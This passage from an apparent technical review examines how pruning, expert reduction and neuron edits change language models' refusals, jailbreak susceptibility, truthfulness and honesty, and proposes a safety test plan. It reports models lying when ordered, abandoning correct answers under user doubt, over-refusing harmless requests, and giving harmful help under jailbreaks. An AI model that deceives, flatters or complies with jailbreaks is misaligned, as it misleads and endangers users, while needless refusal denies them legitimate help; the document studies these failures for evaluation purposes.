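| Llama-2-7B | Unpruned | 16 | 9 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary instructions | 17 | 24 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 17 | 13 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unpruned | 1 | 1 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary instructions | 4 | 13 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 1 | 4 | 61.4 |

Calibrating the pruning on refusals prevented most of the loss of safety under attack, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in Llama-2 and 0.3 in Llama-3. Almost none of this effect on safety appears with plain requests, particularly in Llama-2. But the calibration and test prompts came from the same collection, so the protection may be weaker for other kinds of harm.

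Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a shift in the refusal direction. The direction moved in pruned models but stayed almost the same in quantized ones, with a cosine of at least 0.99 to the original. However, the size of the shift doesn't predict how much safety is lost. In Llama-2, calibrating on refusals shifted the direction more than calibrating on ordinary instructions did (a cosine of 0.35 versus 0.54), yet it left the model safer under attack. Llama-3 showed the same pattern.

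They repaired some of the damage by slightly amplifying one layer's output along the original refusal direction, which is Astra's loop edit with the sign reversed. In Llama-2 calibrated on ordinary instructions, this lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 24% to about 14% and changed accuracy by at most one point on any task. They didn't report false refusals, which such an edit could increase.

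Another approach is to choose what to protect while the model runs. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, modified a method that removes different neurons and attention channels depending on the input. Their version compares the model's activations with those from earlier harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, it keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts. With 30% of the channels removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak collection, compared with 38% for the original method and 32% for random pruning.

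Patel and colleagues give no scores on general benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the extra refusals came with a loss of accuracy. They also found that toxicity fell at high pruning levels, but caution that this may be because the text became flatter and less coherent.

### Running fewer experts

The clearest example of safety weakening unnoticed comes from mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small network called a router chooses the few experts that process each token. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way to speed them up by using fewer experts per token. The skipped experts contribute nothing to the reply but stay in memory, so this is ablation rather than permanent pruning.

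They kept about two-thirds of the experts that each model normally uses, a level that earlier work recommends based on accuracy. They sent the models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The table shows the percentage of replies that a classifier judged harmful before and after the change.

| Model | Experts used per token | Plain requests | With jailbreak |
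|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 46.6 → 65.0 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 3.4 → 2.8 | 24.2 → 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 12.3 → 15.7 | 43.6 → 50.2 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 8.7 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 10.0 → 5.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 37.3 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 81.6 |

MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points and GSM8K by at most 3.5. In Qwen1.5-MoE, compliance with harmful requests under the jailbreak rose by 18.4 points, while GSM8K fell by 2.4. A test with only plain harmful requests would have shown none of this increase. The same model's false refusals fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which a developer could easily take for an improvement.

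It is clearer that the effect exists than how large it is. When two people labelled replies without knowing which version had produced them, clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and by 2.5 points for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek increase could be chance. Reruns of the unchanged models never differed by more than 2.75 points.

Part of the variation between models comes from how they combine their experts. The layer's output is

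$$y(x) = s(x) + \sum_{i \in T} w_i(x)\, f_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ are the chosen experts, $w_i$ their weights, and $s$ the output of any shared experts that process every token. Suppose the weights are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Dropping the last expert lowers the total weight from 0.65 to 0.60. Some models rescale the remaining weights so that the total stays the same, but the three with significant losses don't. Lowering the total without removing an expert was enough to raise harmful compliance in all three.

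The results also strengthen the case that the first words of a reply decide whether a model refuses, which steering studies had only suggested. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original reply at the first token. Using fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful replies for Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% for OLMoE.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, and fewer after that. On 889 new requests with the same jailbreak, harmful compliance then rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points, instead of 5.8 to 21.4. This protection is weaker when a jailbreak dictates the opening words, because whether the model refuses may then depend on later tokens. It also can't be used after permanent pruning, because the removed experts can no longer be run.

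Permanent pruning can remove many more experts. Lasby and colleagues (2026), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half of the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, with almost no loss in code generation. As vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* explains, the method scores expert $j$ by

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{t} g_j(t)\,\lVert f_j(t)\rVert_2,$$

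where the sum covers the $N_j$ calibration tokens that the router sends to the expert, and $g_j$ is the expert's weight. Because this is an average, an expert that rarely runs can still score highly. But if the calibration text contains no harmful requests, the expert's role in refusing them doesn't affect its score.

*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* supports that concern. In tests on Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B, the effects of pruning and merging experts depended strongly on the proportion of safety data. Some heavily pruned models looked more stable on fairness benchmarks, even though their replies to the same prompts had drifted further from the original model's.

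### Retraining can hide a loss of refusals

After pruning, developers often retrain a model briefly to recover its abilities. When Dhoka and colleagues deleted layers, the damage was obvious, and mathematics scores fell to at most 7% of their original values. A subtler loss came when they retrained the models on about a million tokens.

The safety score was the average of two rates: the share of unsafe XSTest prompts a model refused and the share of harmless ones it answered. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and answered 49% of the harmless ones, for a score of 73%. A model retrained on a mixture without safety examples refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and answered 94% of the harmless ones, for a score of 72%.

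By this score, retraining restored 99% of the model's safety, although the model refused only about half as many unsafe prompts as before pruning. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored 96%, but the model still refused 59% of the harmless prompts. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts separately.

### Removing weights to make a model safer

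Pruning can also target harmful behaviour. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing selected weights raised a model's refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model assigned lower probability to the first words of unsafe answers and higher probability to refusal phrases, while its predictions on the harmful prompts themselves hardly changed. General damage would probably have worsened all of these predictions, so this looks like a real change in refusal. The refusal rate doesn't show how many harmless requests the model also refused.

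*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which a developer can then remove. The table shows Qwen3.5's percentage accuracy on biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and on two general benchmarks. It includes results for gradient ascent, a simpler method that trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material.

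| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Removable experts | 32.4 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered the WMDP score more than removing the experts did, to the 25% that guessing would give with four options per question. The model seems to have lost all its hazardous knowledge, but its other scores show that it also lost nearly all its other knowledge. Removing the experts kept most of the model's general ability, with a loss of 5.2 points on MMLU. Having less hazardous knowledge limits the harm a model can do, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse.

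A model's refusals and its ability to give harmful answers can fall together. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers from models without safety training, the models gave fewer harmful answers and also refused less often. A test that counted only refusals would have rated them as less safe than before, despite the drop in harmful answers.

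## What edits do to truthfulness and honesty

An edit can make a model less truthful by destroying a fact it had stored, or less honest by making it contradict a fact it still stores. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to check whether the model still stores the fact, as well as checking its answer.

### Comparing what a model knows with what it says

One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Researchers run the model on statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and record the activation vector $h$ at one layer. They then fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

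$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If the probe also works on topics it wasn't trained on, the activations contain some general information about truth. The tester can then compare the probe's result with the model's answer.

| Probe separates true from false | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
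| Yes | Correct | The model knows the fact and says so |
| Yes | Wrong | The model may be dishonest, or may have failed to use what it knows |
| No | Wrong | The model has lost the fact, or the probe has failed |
| No | Correct | The probe has failed, or the model guessed well |

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is dishonest, even if a probe can detect the right answer in its internal state. Before Koltcov and colleagues edited their model to label emotions, its internal state already contained information about the emotion, but the model rarely used it in its answers. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because an edit can move it to where the old probe can't detect it. Testers should therefore train a new probe on the edited model.

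Another method is to ask a question plainly, then ask it again while ordering or pressuring the model to lie. If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, the correct answer is probably still stored in the model. This test doesn't require access to activations.

### Pruning blurs the internal signal

Fu, Li and colleagues (*Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, 2025) tested whether probes still work after pruning. They removed half the weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained new probes on the pruned model. The statements they used covered six topics, including chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors, each in a plain and a negated form. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training.

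They tried four kinds of probe. Logistic regression uses the formula above. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, much like a steering vector. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives opposite results for a statement and its negation, without labels. TTPD separates the truth of a statement from whether it contains "not". The table shows average accuracy in per cent for three ways of dividing the pruning between layers, all calibrated on ordinary web text.

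| Probe | Unpruned | Wanda (uniform) | OWL | TPLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| Mass-mean | 90.2 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| TTPD | 93.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

Every probe became less accurate, but the drops don't measure how much knowledge the model lost. On negated statements about cities, uniform pruning lowered the logistic probe's accuracy from 99% to 72%, but the mass-mean probe's only from almost 100% to 95%. Both probes were tested on the same pruned model, so most of the information must have survived in a form that the logistic probe didn't detect. On plain statements about cities, the logistic probe did better (90% against 76%), so a tester using either probe alone could easily mistake its failure for lost knowledge.

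The last column of the table shows the method that Fu and colleagues propose for protecting the signal. They first measured how well each layer separates true statements from false ones by dividing the variance between the two groups by the variance within them. The middle layers separated them best, but pruning those layers less and the others more gave slightly worse probes than uniform pruning, probably because it removed important weights from the early layers.

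OWL, an existing method, prunes less in layers where many weights have importance scores far above the layer's average. TPLO uses OWL's allocation for the first ten layers and the separation-based allocation for the rest, then adjusts total pruning to 50%. TPLO recovered about a quarter of the logistic probe's loss. For three of the four probes, OWL alone provided more than two-thirds of TPLO's improvement over uniform pruning.

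Uniform pruning also lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 82.5% to 60.5% and on a set of arithmetic word problems from 79% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the model. The study shows that if a pruned model lied, its activations would be a less reliable way to catch it. It doesn't show that pruned models lie more often, because the probes were applied to statements that the researchers had written.

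### What a TruthfulQA score can hide

Fu and colleagues also tested the pruned models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model passes a question if it gives the best answer the highest probability. In the open version, the model writes its own answer, and GPT-4o judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. The table gives the results in per cent.

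| Model | Pruning | Best answer preferred | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.6 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 29.2 | 55.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TPLO | 29.5 | 57.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 33.5 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | Wanda | 24.1 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | TPLO | 24.6 | 60.7 | 51.9 |

Pruning clearly made both models less truthful. TPLO's advantage over Wanda is small enough to be due to chance. The advantage grew slightly when Fu and colleagues added expanded TruthfulQA answers to the calibration text, but that exposed the method to material from the test.

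A model can raise its score in the "truthful" column by declining to answer. The prompt tells it to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and that reply counts as truthful but uninformative. Even if every informative answer from the unpruned Llama-3.1 was truthful, at least 32.6% of its replies, more than half of its truthful ones, were truthful but uninformative. An edit could therefore lower this model's truthfulness score by making it more willing to answer, or raise the score by making it more evasive, without changing what it believes.

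Fu and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get an overall score, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the product equals the share of answers that were both truthful and informative only if the two properties are independent. For the unpruned Llama-3.1, the product is 16.5%, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 27.5%.

The same change can also appear to help or harm a model depending on which multiple-choice score is reported. DoLa, a method that changes how a model generates text, lowered the unpruned Llama-3.1's score in the table from 38.6% to 37.1%. But it raised another TruthfulQA score, based on the combined probability of all the correct answers, from 58.7% to 66.5%.

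Steer2Edit, which writes steering vectors into individual neurons and attention heads, shows how much a weight edit's measured effect can depend on the scoring. Sun and colleagues computed a truthfulness vector from truthful and hallucinated answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested the edited models on other questions. A model passed a question if it gave a truthful answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while its average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. At matched accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 9.8% in truthfulness on average.

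Guessing between two answers would score about 50%. The unedited model scored below that because the questions are designed to make false answers attractive. An edit that only removed the model's tendency to choose those answers would therefore raise its score by about ten points without making it favor true ones. The published percentages fit a test of 409 questions, which would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a score of 53.1% isn't clearly better than guessing.

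Some broken models scored even higher for truthfulness. When Sun and colleagues replaced their sparse edit of Llama with one that changed many more components, the model got every mathematics, programming and common-sense question wrong but scored 58.0% for truthfulness. A variant of the Gemma-2-2B edit scored 58.7% for truthfulness with an average accuracy of 2%, while Steer2Edit itself scored 57.0% with an average accuracy of 44.4%. These models are very unlikely to have become more truthful. They may have favoured answers of a certain length or wording that happened to be true slightly more often than not.

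Steer2Edit's own models kept most of their accuracy, so their gains may be real. Llama also improved on a second test of factual accuracy, from 41.5% to 54.2%. Evaluating the answers the models write themselves, and probing whether their internal signals had changed, would provide stronger evidence.

### A few neurons linked to made-up answers

The truthfulness edits in Steer2Edit mostly changed attention heads, and editing neurons had a negligible effect in Gemma. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *H-Neurons* that a very small number of neurons can help predict when a model will hallucinate, that is, give a plausible but false answer.

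They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured its share of the layer's output while the model wrote the answer itself:

$$c_i(x) = \frac{\lVert a_i(x)\,d_i \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert}.$$

They then trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from these shares, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept positive weights are the "H-Neurons". The classifiers used between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, that was about nine out of 458,752.

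On new trivia questions, these classifiers detected hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. Accuracy varied more on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. It was between 72% and 97% for five models but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than that model's random-neuron classifier.

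To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models ran. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant in four ways:

- accepting a false premise in a question;
- repeating false information from the prompt;
- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubted it;
- giving harmful help in response to a jailbreak.

Suppressing the neurons generally reduced all four. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. If so, hallucination and harmful compliance are partly the same problem, and a single edit could improve or worsen both.

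The effect seems modest. Compliance rose with neuron activity, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points, switching the neurons off completely would reduce compliance by only two or three points on average. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user first rose and then fell as the neurons became more active.

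The harms of suppression are less clear. All four tests give higher scores for resistance, and none counts false refusals. Gao and colleagues warn that simple suppression isn't enough and that any edit has to preserve helpfulness, but they don't quantify any loss of helpfulness. Their selection procedure did favour neurons whose suppression left the model able to answer trivia questions.

Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a search for edits that raise accuracy might strengthen neurons that make a model guess, possibly including the H-Neurons. Protecting only the neurons that safety training changed wouldn't prevent this. The H-Neurons could already be used to predict hallucinations in the base models, and in most of the models instruction tuning changed them less than it changed other neurons.

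### An edit against lying on request

Most of this evidence concerns factual accuracy rather than honesty. TruthfulQA doesn't compare a model's answers with its beliefs, and the H-Neurons were identified using questions that the models always got wrong, so the models may have had no correct belief to hide. The test in which a user doubts the model's answer comes closer to measuring honesty, because the model has already given the right answer.

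*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured honesty more directly. Its main test comes from LIARS' BENCH and uses a system prompt that orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. The researchers first asked the unedited model plainly whether each statement was true and took its answer as its belief, even if the answer was wrong. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

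The edit itself compares two sets of prompts, one asking for false answers to simple questions and the other asking for true answers. Let $n_j^F$ and $n_j^T$ be the average size of input $j$ to a weight matrix under the two kinds of prompt. The score of a weight is

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{r\,n_j^F - n_j^T}{1 + r}.$$

With $r = 0.37$, the score is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as large when the prompt asks for a falsehood. The method selects the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix and weakens, deletes or reverses them. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of the weights had positive scores, and editing those alone worked equally well. In a related experiment, the weights with positive scores were all output weights of neurons and attention heads.

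The table shows how often the models were honest when ordered to lie. It includes results for an honesty instruction in the system prompt as an alternative to the edit. The last column shows how often the models followed 150 legitimate requests for a false statement, such as a line for a character in a story. All figures are percentages. The OLMo honesty results come from a single run with a different judge.

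| Model | Honest, unedited | Honest, with prompt | Honest, edited | Legitimate requests followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 66.7 | 87.7 | 96.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 88.0 → 78.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | 90.8 | 82.7 → 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 80.7 → 72.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 70.7 → 74.7 |

The paper reports an average rise from 63.0% to 84.9% across five models. Its main table lists OLMo-2-7B, but the averages appear to include OLMo-2-1B instead. The results for OLMo-2-7B also conflict, because the edit beats the honesty prompt by 3.4 points in the main table but loses to it by at least nine points in a separate study of model sizes. These discrepancies don't affect the gains for the other four models.

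After the edit, four models followed legitimate requests less often, by 8 to 29 points. They seldom refused, and more often corrected the false statement the request called for, for example by having the character admit that it was wrong. Llama was affected most in role-play, where the share of requests it followed fell from 98% to 54%. Like false refusals, these corrections are failures to follow legitimate requests, and a test that contained only harmful orders to lie would have missed them.

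The edits also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 in Llama, and lowered the average IFEval score by 6.2 points. These losses make it harder to tell a change in honesty from a change in knowledge. The researchers recorded each model's beliefs before the edit, so a model whose beliefs changed with the edit would count as lying even if it reported its new beliefs accurately.

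The edit also seems to weaken obedience to orders to lie rather than dishonesty in general. It had almost no effect when the situation gave the model a reason to lie but nobody ordered it to. Edits built from requests for fictional or mistaken answers reduced lying by 22 and 18 points, while edits built from explicit orders to lie reduced it by only 13.5. If the edit had removed an intention to deceive, the edits built from explicit orders should have reduced lying the most.

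When a conversation already contained a false answer from the model, one version of the edit raised the share of honest replies from 21% to 90% in Llama but lowered it from 58% to 51% in Falcon.

An edit that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built to reduce sexist replies also made Llama more honest when instructed to lie, although they used no prompts about lying to build it. They suggest that this edit and their honesty edit both weaken a shared mechanism for following such instructions. When they instead strengthened the weights selected for the honesty edit, Llama lied about 12 points more often. An edit that improves instruction following, as Astra's did in Qwen, might therefore make a model more likely to lie when told to, even if the edit removes none of its knowledge.

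## Safety tests that should accompany a weight edit

A team can find many of the losses described so far by comparing how the original and edited models reply to the same safety prompts. The result depends on how the team scores the replies, how many prompts it uses and which behaviours they cover. Common shortcuts, such as counting refusal phrases or checking perplexity, can make a safe edit look dangerous, or the reverse.

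### Fifty neurons and the wording of refusals

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons that control refusal in Qwen3-4B. They ran 16 harmful requests through the model twice, once as written and once with letters swapped in the dangerous words, so that "methamphetamine" became "metahmphetamine". A person can still read the misspelt word, but the model is less likely to recognise it. They then scored each neuron $i$ by

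$$I_i = (r^\top d_i)\,(\tilde a_i - a_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are its activations with the normal and the misspelt request, and $d_i$ is its output column. The vector $r$ points from opening words like "Sure" towards opening words like "Sorry". A neuron gets a large score, positive or negative, if it reacts to the dangerous word and also affects whether the reply opens with a refusal.

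Liu and colleagues ablated the 50 neurons with the largest scores, out of 350,208. This cut the model's initial preference for refusal words by 64% on the 16 requests and by 57% on 200 new ones from HarmBench. Ablating 50 random neurons in the same layers changed this preference by 0.2%.

The effect on whole replies was very different. On AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, the ablation changed the form of 80% of the replies. In 296 cases, the model gave a warning instead of its usual refusal. For example, when asked for a hacking tutorial, the original model said it was unable to assist, while the ablated one explained that hacking into someone's computer without consent is illegal. Only three replies counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. Searching for phrases like "I'm unable to assist" would miss most of the warnings and make it look as if safety had collapsed.

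The figure of three may be too reassuring, though. Liu and colleagues labelled another 96 replies unclear, and some of those began to produce what the user had asked for. A request for climate-change denial, for instance, led to the opening of an article called "The Climate Change Myth". If all 96 were harmful, the total would be 99 replies, or 19%. (The published categories add up to only about 76% of the prompts, so they don't fully account for the 80%.)

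In a cruder check of the same edit, Liu and colleagues generated 60 tokens of each reply to the 16 original requests and counted 12 of 14 refusals (86%) as having turned into compliance, compared with 0.6% on AdvBench. The prompts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from sorting replies into only two groups, with no category for warnings.

The opening words can also contradict the rest of a reply. When Liu and colleagues ablated ten neurons in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B and prompted it to confirm that London is the capital of France, it began "Yes, that is correct" and then gave Paris as the capital.

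A tester therefore needs to read whole replies and sort them into at least five groups: refusals, warnings without help, usable help, unclear replies and garbled text. A judge model can do most of the sorting, but people should check the unclear replies. The phrase count is still useful as a second measure. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares a judge's ratings with keyword counts to test whether ablating safety neurons removes the decision to refuse or only the usual phrasing. If the phrase count falls much further than the judge's count of refusals, the edit has mainly changed the wording.

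### Checks that a poor edit can pass

Before running safety tests, a team might check that its method picks the same neurons each time, that perplexity stays low and that the edit works on the examples used to find it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit can pass each of these checks and still be bad.

A ranking of weight-matrix rows by importance can be reproducible and still wrong. One study compared seven ways of ranking rows and edited models by setting rows to zero, which switches a neuron off if the row feeds one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a method based on average activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But setting the 30% of rows it ranked lowest to zero raised perplexity to about 140,000. A ranking that combined two attribution methods was less stable, with a correlation of 0.945, but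 perplexity rose only to 66.

Eswar and colleagues then used row deletion to make models refuse more harmful requests. They produced 70 edited models from four chat models, each edit aimed at one of five kinds of harm, and chose most of the rows using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For each edit based on attribution, they tried at least 36 settings. They kept the one that refused the most harmful requests while refusing no more than 10% of the harmless ones and keeping perplexity at or below 100. (One edit needed a looser limit on false refusals.)

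For hate and crime, the best edits of Llama-3.1-8B scored very well on these criteria but made the model worse on two other benchmarks. The edited models refused 82% to 95% of harmful requests and at most 8% of harmless ones, and perplexity rose by only two to four. On OR-Bench-Hard, false refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, so the limit on false refusals had held only for harmless requests like those in the search. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 22 to 34 points.

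The perplexity limit offered little protection either. Some edits for medical and legal requests were well within it, with perplexities of 40 to 52, but the edited models could no longer solve GSM8K problems. When Eswar and colleagues chose rows by average activation, the edit reduced refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%, the opposite of its intended effect.

### What to test

The table sets out a minimum test plan. It includes two benchmarks that earlier sections didn't use. AgentHarm gives a model simulated tools and harmful tasks that take several steps. MultiJail contains the same harmful requests in ten languages.

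| Behaviour | Prompts | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | HarmBench, plain and with jailbreaks | Replies that give usable help |
| Refusal of unsafe prompts | XSTest's unsafe half, SorryBench | Refusals, warnings, unclear and garbled replies, by type of harm |
| False refusal | XSTest's safe half, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests refused |
| Honesty under pressure | LIARS' BENCH, requests for fiction | Replies that contradict the model's belief; legitimate requests followed |
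| Sycophancy | Challenges to correct answers, questions with false premises | Correct answers abandoned; false premises accepted |
| Multi-turn and tool use | Repeated and gradual requests, AgentHarm | Harmful steps completed, and the turn at which refusal failed |
| Other languages | MultiJail, harmless requests in the same languages | Harmful compliance and false refusals in each language |

Harmful compliance and refusal need separate rows because either can change without the other. The 50-neuron ablation removed hundreds of standard refusals but produced little clear compliance. An edit that fixes incomplete answers could increase harmful help without changing how often the model refuses.

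Separate results for each type of harm matter because an edit can strengthen one kind of refusal and weaken another. When Liu and colleagues ablated their 50 neurons, 7 of 17 replies about suicide went from unclear to firmly refusing. The neuron that scored highest for refusal in general wasn't among the top 500 for suicide.

To test honesty, a tester should record each model's beliefs separately, so that a wrong answer doesn't count as a lie when the edit has destroyed the model's knowledge of the fact. TruthfulQA can't replace this test because it doesn't compare answers with beliefs.

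A test for sycophancy also needs two kinds of prompt: challenges to correct answers and questions with false premises. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-2B 30 factual questions, then challenged its correct answers. The unedited model abandoned 11 of them, but after 20 neurons were ablated it abandoned none. On 200 questions with false premises, however, ablating just ten neurons from the same group reduced the share of premises that the model corrected from 51.5% to zero. The neurons seem to make the model dispute whatever it has just read, which is useful when the user is wrong but harmful when the model's own answer was right. With only one kind of prompt, a test would have made ablating these neurons look like either a complete success or a complete failure.

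Multi-turn tests matter because a neuron that is inactive at the start of a conversation may become active later. Tool use adds a different risk because a model that calls a tool often has to write JSON or code from the first token, which may leave no natural place for a refusal. Its actions can also cause harm even if its final message is polite.

Tests in other languages are necessary because most edits rely on English examples, and because language and refusal can interact inside a model. Liu and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B along a direction that made it answer English prompts in Chinese. A moderate push increased the model's preference for refusal, but a stronger push cut it by about half. A team that tests only one language or one strength could miss this reversal.

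### Which benchmarks can still detect a change

An old benchmark is still useful if the original model's score leaves room for the edit to change it. Many models already score near the top on AdvBench, and most of its requests are so blatant that a moderately weakened model will still refuse them, as Yao's results showed. AdvBench can still detect severe damage, but a good score on it is weak evidence that the edit left safety training intact.

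In 2026 studies of open models, OR-Bench-Hard and the unsafe half of XSTest were more informative. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 30% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before any edit, so an edit could clearly raise or lower the score. For a stronger or more cautious model, a team should first run about 50 prompts from each benchmark on the unedited version. If the model refuses every harmful prompt, the team should add jailbreaks or borderline requests until it sometimes fails.

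All of these benchmarks are public, so a recent model may have seen their prompts, or close copies, during training. It might refuse a familiar request but comply when it is reworded. Rewriting some prompts in each benchmark and keeping the new versions private would help reveal this.

Automated behavioural audits can find problems that no benchmark covers. One language model, the auditor, simulates the user and often the tools over many turns, and another scores the transcripts. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. The auditor can follow up on a hesitant answer or create a situation that the editing team never considered, such as one where an agent finds a reason to hide its own mistake.

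This flexibility makes audits less suited to measuring a small change. The auditor adapts to each reply, so the original and edited models soon receive different prompts, and a difference in their scores may come from the auditor rather than the edit. A team can use the audit to find failures, then turn each one into a fixed set of prompts for both models. The judge can also score a transcript incorrectly, so people should check a sample.

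### How many prompts

Suppose an edited model gives no harmful answers to $n$ harmful prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails on none of 10 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%, so it could still fail on one request in four. The bound falls to 3% with 100 prompts and 1% with 300. For larger tests, it is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. Liu and colleagues report an upper bound of 10% for the model that never gave in on 30 questions.

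The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than 300 different requests, because the model is likely to respond similarly to rewordings of the same request.

A bound on the edited model's failure rate doesn't show whether the edit changed it. For that, the team should send both models the same prompts and compare the replies in pairs. Here is an invented result for 300 prompts:

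| | Edited model safe | Edited model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original model safe | 259 | 10 |
| Original model fails | 1 | 30 |

Only the 11 prompts on which the models differ provide evidence of a change. If the edit had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{0} + \binom{11}{1}}{2^{11}} = \frac{24}{2048} \approx 0.012.$$

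So the edit probably weakened the model's safety. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 31 failures with 40 and give a p-value of about 0.26, and the team might wrongly conclude that the edit had not affected safety.

A high p-value isn't evidence of safety. If four prompts failed only after the edit and one failed only before it, the p-value would be 0.375, but the 95% interval for the increase in the failure rate would run from about −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. A team that had set a limit of two points couldn't approve this edit yet. If 13 of 1,000 prompts failed only after the edit and 3 failed only before it, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.8 points, and the edit would pass.

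With random sampling, the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Running the unedited model twice shows how many prompts get a different outcome without any edit. For borderline prompts, several samples per model are better than one, provided the analysis treats them as repeated measurements of the same prompt.

### Running the tests

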